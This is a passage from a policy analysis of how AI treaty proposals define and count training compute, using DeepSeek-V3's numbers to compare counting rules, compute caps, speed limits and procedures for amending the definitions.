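| Bit-weighted, if all FP8 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 8/16 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Extension of TPP |
| Active parameters, equal count | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published rule |
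| Active parameters, full recomputation | 8 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | Hypothetical |
| Chip-hours at BF16 peak | 9.59 × 10^9 × 989 trillion | 9.5 × 10^24 | Plausible misreading |
| Chip-hours at FP8 peak | 9.59 × 10^9 × 1,979 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Published rule, taken literally |
| Chip-hours at sparse FP8 peak | 9.59 × 10^9 × 3,958 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Plausible misreading |
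| Total parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Plausible misreading |

The highest total is 36 times the lowest, but much of that spread comes from mistakes. Erben and colleagues, Epoch AI, the European Commission and the MIRI draft would all get the active-parameter total, while the Frontier Model Forum's hardware method gives the total at FP8 peak. The two published approaches differ by a factor of nearly six.

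Casper and colleagues would count full recomputation if the run had used it. An inspector could get the BF16-peak total by following the MIRI draft's definition of an H100-equivalent, which gives the chip's FP16 speed. Of the other two misreadings, one comes from using the datasheet's sparse peak and the other from applying the Commission's dense-model shortcut to a mixture-of-experts model.

### The utilization this implies

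Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds gives an average of 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak. Applying 35% utilization to the FP8 peak would double the calculated total to 6.6 × 10^24 operations.

The same check rules out the operation count based on total parameters. Each chip would have had to run at more than three times its FP8 peak for the run to perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the recorded time.

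### Factors that can't be multiplied together

It is tempting to treat each choice as a separate factor: 18 for total parameters, 2 for bit weighting, 1.33 for recomputation, 2.9 for idle time, 2 for the FP8 peak and 2 for sparsity. Multiplied together, they suggest a spread of about 560. No pair of consistent counts is that far apart, because several of these factors belong to different methods:

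- The ratio of total to active parameters affects only an architecture-based count. Chip-hours are the same whatever the inspector takes *P* to mean.
- Recomputation adds a third to an architecture-based count of executed operations, but a peak-based count already includes the time the chips spent on it.
- The choice between BF16 and FP8 peaks affects only a hardware-based count. Bit weighting cancels it, since half of the FP8-peak total is again 9.5 × 10^24.
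- The sparse peak is also irrelevant to a count from the architecture.

Some factors combine. Someone who used total parameters and also assumed full recomputation would report 7.9 × 10^25 operations, 48 times the bit-weighted count. A declaration can therefore be wrong by more than the 36-fold spread between the seven totals in the table.

### A more careful count

The short formula leaves out the attention steps that use no parameters. These steps take more operations than usual in DeepSeek-V3 because its 128 attention heads together process vectors much longer than the model's width of 7,168. Assuming sequences of 4,096 tokens, and counting only the half of the attention grid that the causal mask permits, these steps add about 14% to the short formula's result.

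The test suggested earlier would require a detailed formula when the average passage is longer than 0.6 times the model's width. It would have missed this case, where the average is 0.57 times the width, because it assumed a standard design in which the heads together are as wide as the model. A treaty would do better to require developers to calculate the attention steps directly and include them whenever they exceed 5%.

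Attention also changes the bit-weighted count, because DeepSeek kept attention, the output projection and the routers in longer number formats. The table treats all of them as 16-bit.

| Part of the model | Format | Operations | Bit-weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices in the 61 layers, except routers | FP8 | 3.16 × 10^24 | 1.58 × 10^24 |
| Output projection and routers | 16-bit | 0.09 × 10^24 | 0.09 × 10^24 |
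| Attention steps without parameters | 16-bit | 0.45 × 10^24 | 0.45 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Describing the run as "all FP8" therefore understates the bit-weighted count by over a fifth. The utilization figures also change. On this count, the chips achieved 39% of the BF16 peak, or about 22% of a combined peak that reflects the mix of formats.

DeepSeek also trained the model to predict the token after next, using a small extra module. This adds roughly another 4%, based on the published layer sizes.

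DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that take little compute and a group of attention matrices with about 55 million parameters per layer. Running those matrices forward a second time adds about 3%, so a rule that counts recomputation would raise the short formula's total to 3.4 × 10^24, not 4.4 × 10^24.

These corrections are too small to matter at most caps. The rest of the comparison uses the seven simpler totals.

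### Caps in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four of them specify compute limits.

| Proposal | Prohibited training total | Total that triggers licensing or monitoring | Prohibited speed (FLOP/s) | Speed that triggers licensing or monitoring (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s |
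| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The 10^25 cap comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global "pause button" on AI training. Miotti and colleagues propose their cap in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes his in *Keep the Future Human*. The prohibited totals differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than any counting rule can account for, because the writers disagree about how much training is safe.

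The next table compares DeepSeek-V3's totals with the three caps. The last column shows how many tokens DeepSeek could have used to train the same model, at the same efficiency, without exceeding 10^24.

| Count | Total | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 | Most tokens under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-weighted | 1.6 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under | 9.0 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under | 4.5 trillion |
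| Full recomputation | 4.4 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under | 3.4 trillion |
| BF16 peak | 9.5 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under | 1.6 trillion |
| FP8 peak | 1.9 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Under | 0.78 trillion |
| Sparse FP8 peak | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Under | 0.39 trillion |
| Total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Under | 0.25 trillion |

Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 cap would prohibit the run under three of the seven counts and permit it under the other four. The other two proposals that use 10^25 as a trigger would have required DeepSeek to get a licence only under the same three counts. The BF16-peak total is close to the threshold, and including DeepSeek's later training stages, which took another 124,000 chip-hours, raises it to 9.9 × 10^24.

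DeepSeek-V3 is over the 10^24 cap and under the 10^27 cap by every count, but the counts agree partly by chance. If DeepSeek had stopped training at 2 trillion tokens, counting by active parameters would give 4.4 × 10^23 operations and counting by BF16 peak would give 1.3 × 10^24, on opposite sides of the MIRI draft's 10^24 cap. A run of 10^26 operations by active parameters, with the same sparsity and efficiency as DeepSeek-V3, would come to 5.8 × 10^26 at FP8 peak, which is under the 10^27 cap, and 1.8 × 10^27 by total parameters, which is over it.

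#### Later training and speed limits

The MIRI draft has a separate cap of 10^23 operations for post-training, which includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Suppose a developer used 124,000 H800-hours for further training of such a model, as DeepSeek did, and the work counted as a single run. If the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training, they would perform 1.5 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the cap. If the training was in FP8 and the treaty weighted operations by bit length, the total would be 7.6 × 10^22, which the draft permits.

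Limits on speed have the same weakness unless they name a format. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s falls below Miotti and colleagues' prohibition threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, even at the sparse FP8 peak. A cluster of 6,000 would be under the threshold in BF16, at 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but over it in FP8, at 1.2 × 10^19. Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by defining their limit in H100-equivalents and stating the FP16 speed.

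### Whether the proposals define an operation

Only the MIRI draft clearly tries to. Besides the higher-of-two rule, its definition says that FLOP measures training by "the number of mathematical operations done". Read literally, "done" includes recomputation, padding and steps later lost to a hardware failure, although the draft's commentary doesn't discuss them. The draft also doesn't say whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, though "mathematical operations" suggests two.

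MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* rightly acknowledges that FLOP counting in the draft agreement still has technical ambiguities and needs a more precise definition.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list tamper-proof FLOP caps among their technical mechanisms, but the summary of their proposal doesn't define a FLOP. A limit built into a chip would most naturally count executed operations. Koopmanschap and Barten give the levels in Miotti and colleagues' proposal without a counting rule, as they do for the other proposals.

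The appendixes to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* have the most detailed accounting rules, but these mainly determine which computations belong to a model. They start from a "compute causal graph" of every digital computation whose result could have changed the model's output. The graph includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that supplied data, and so on backwards until a human has made a significant change to the input. The rules give the total "in FLOP or other units" but don't specify a number format or define an operation.

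Under the causal test, recomputation counts, because an error in a recomputed activation would give the backward pass a wrong number and change the model. Steps lost in a failure don't count, because the final model doesn't depend on them. Operations on padded positions don't count either, because the software discards their outputs. But calculations of memory addresses and loop counters do count, since an error in either could change the model, and nobody records those calculations.

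For a single network trained on human-created data, Keep the Future Human then approximates the total with the training compute "as customarily reported". Customary figures usually leave out recomputation, so the approximation can be a quarter lower than the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap would be only about 3%. Outside data matters more, since the causal test would include the compute behind the DeepSeek-R1 outputs used to train V3, which the 3.3 × 10^24 figure leaves out.

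Discarded trials are also a difficulty, because the appendix excludes them if a human decided which to keep. A developer could therefore run ten versions, have an engineer pick the best, and count only one. If the choice were automated, all ten would presumably be included in the graph, even though the arithmetic is the same.

### Matching a cap to its counting rule

MIRI justifies the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations partly by noting that it is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). These estimates come from Epoch AI's database, which counts every operation on active parameters equally. The cap therefore implicitly uses Epoch AI's counting convention, whether or not the treaty specifies it.

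The estimate for gpt-oss-120B may be less reliable than the one for DeepSeek. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a token count for the model, so the estimate may come from chip-hours and an assumed utilization.

If negotiators changed the counting rule but kept the same number, they would unintentionally change how much training the cap allows. If the rule counted operations at the hardware's peak FP8 rate, a limit of 10^24 would allow a developer as efficient as DeepSeek to perform only 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

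The obvious way to adjust the cap for a new counting rule is to scale it by the change in DeepSeek-V3's total. For a count at the peak of the format used, that total rises from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, a factor of 5.8, so a cap of 10^24 becomes 5.8 × 10^24.

The conversion is exact for DeepSeek-V3 but can be badly wrong for a different kind of model. Assuming no recomputation, the last column below shows how many operations the converted caps would allow in a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, which used a dense model, 16-bit formats and 35% utilization.

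| New counting rule | Converted cap | Operations allowed in a run like Llama's |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-weighted | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Active parameters, equal count | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Full recomputation counts | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at the peak of the format used | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Total parameters | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

Converting the cap to total parameters would let a dense model use 18 times the intended compute. The bit-weighted conversion would instead halve the intended allowance for a 16-bit run.

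No single multiplier can convert counts from one rule to another, because the rules treat design choices differently and developers make different choices. It is better to fix the definition first, recount a varied set of existing models under it, and then choose the cap. The set should include dense and mixture-of-experts models, models trained in long and short number formats, and models trained on clusters with good and bad utilization. Scher and colleagues write that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so there are plenty to choose from, although many developers disclose too little for a full recount.

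If the treaty counts active parameters and gives all formats of up to 16 bits equal weight, the current 10^24 figure needs almost no conversion. This gives the rule a practical advantage over the alternatives, since most published estimates for open models already follow it.

### Amending the definition

A definition that suits FP8 and today's mixture-of-experts models may not suit their replacements. Article III of the MIRI draft addresses this by creating a Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General can propose changes to technical definitions needed for the articles on training limits and chips, among others. The article also creates an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to set policy.

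The draft lets the Director-General change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Executive Council's approval, which either country can refuse.

The emergency route covers thresholds, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but it doesn't mention definitions. If developers found a training method that the counting rule missed, the Director-General could lower the cap immediately but could only propose a correction to the rule. The draft should also say whether a proposed definition needs active approval from both countries or stands unless one of them objects. Either reading is possible, because the Council's own decisions require consensus, while each member can veto decisions by the technical body.

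Adjusting the cap to compensate for a faulty definition affects every run, not only the miscounted ones. Suppose the treaty used a bit-weighted count and some developers moved from FP8 to FP4. The technical body could halve the cap to keep their runs the same size, but that would also halve the allowance for anyone still using FP8. Correcting the weight for FP4 would affect only the FP4 runs.

The rule proposed earlier, max(1, *b* / 16), would need fewer amendments, because each operation in any new format of 16 bits or fewer would count as one operation. The list of peak speeds would still need an entry for every new chip. Scher and colleagues already leave many technical details to annexes. A treaty could likewise put the basic rule in its main text and the list of chips in an annex that the technical body updates routinely.

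Changes to the counting rule itself should follow a more formal process. Before adopting one, the technical body could publish totals for the reference models, including DeepSeek-V3, under the old and new definitions. If the change is meant only to keep up with technology, the cap should move so that those models stay in roughly the same position relative to it. If the cap doesn't move in proportion to the totals, negotiators could see that a stricter or looser limit is being proposed as a technical correction.

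The cap will probably need to change for other reasons too. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and expects newer data to show a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a twofold counting error equals about eight months of progress. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, but the proposal has no procedure for changing how the agency counts.

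The timing of a change matters because training runs are long, with DeepSeek-V3's pre-training taking about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Suppose a developer had approval for a 54-day run of 8 × 10^23 operations, and the Director-General used the emergency power on day ten to halve the cap to 5 × 10^23. The developer would apparently have to stop, since the draft requires countries to halt any run they find above the threshold. If the Council then let the change lapse, the run would be legal again on day forty, though it might still need approval to resume.

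A treaty could let approved runs finish under the definition that applied when they started, and allow them to be stopped only if inspectors see a specific danger. Routine changes to the definition could take effect on a fixed date, with several months' notice, so that developers know which rule will govern a run before they commit chips to it.
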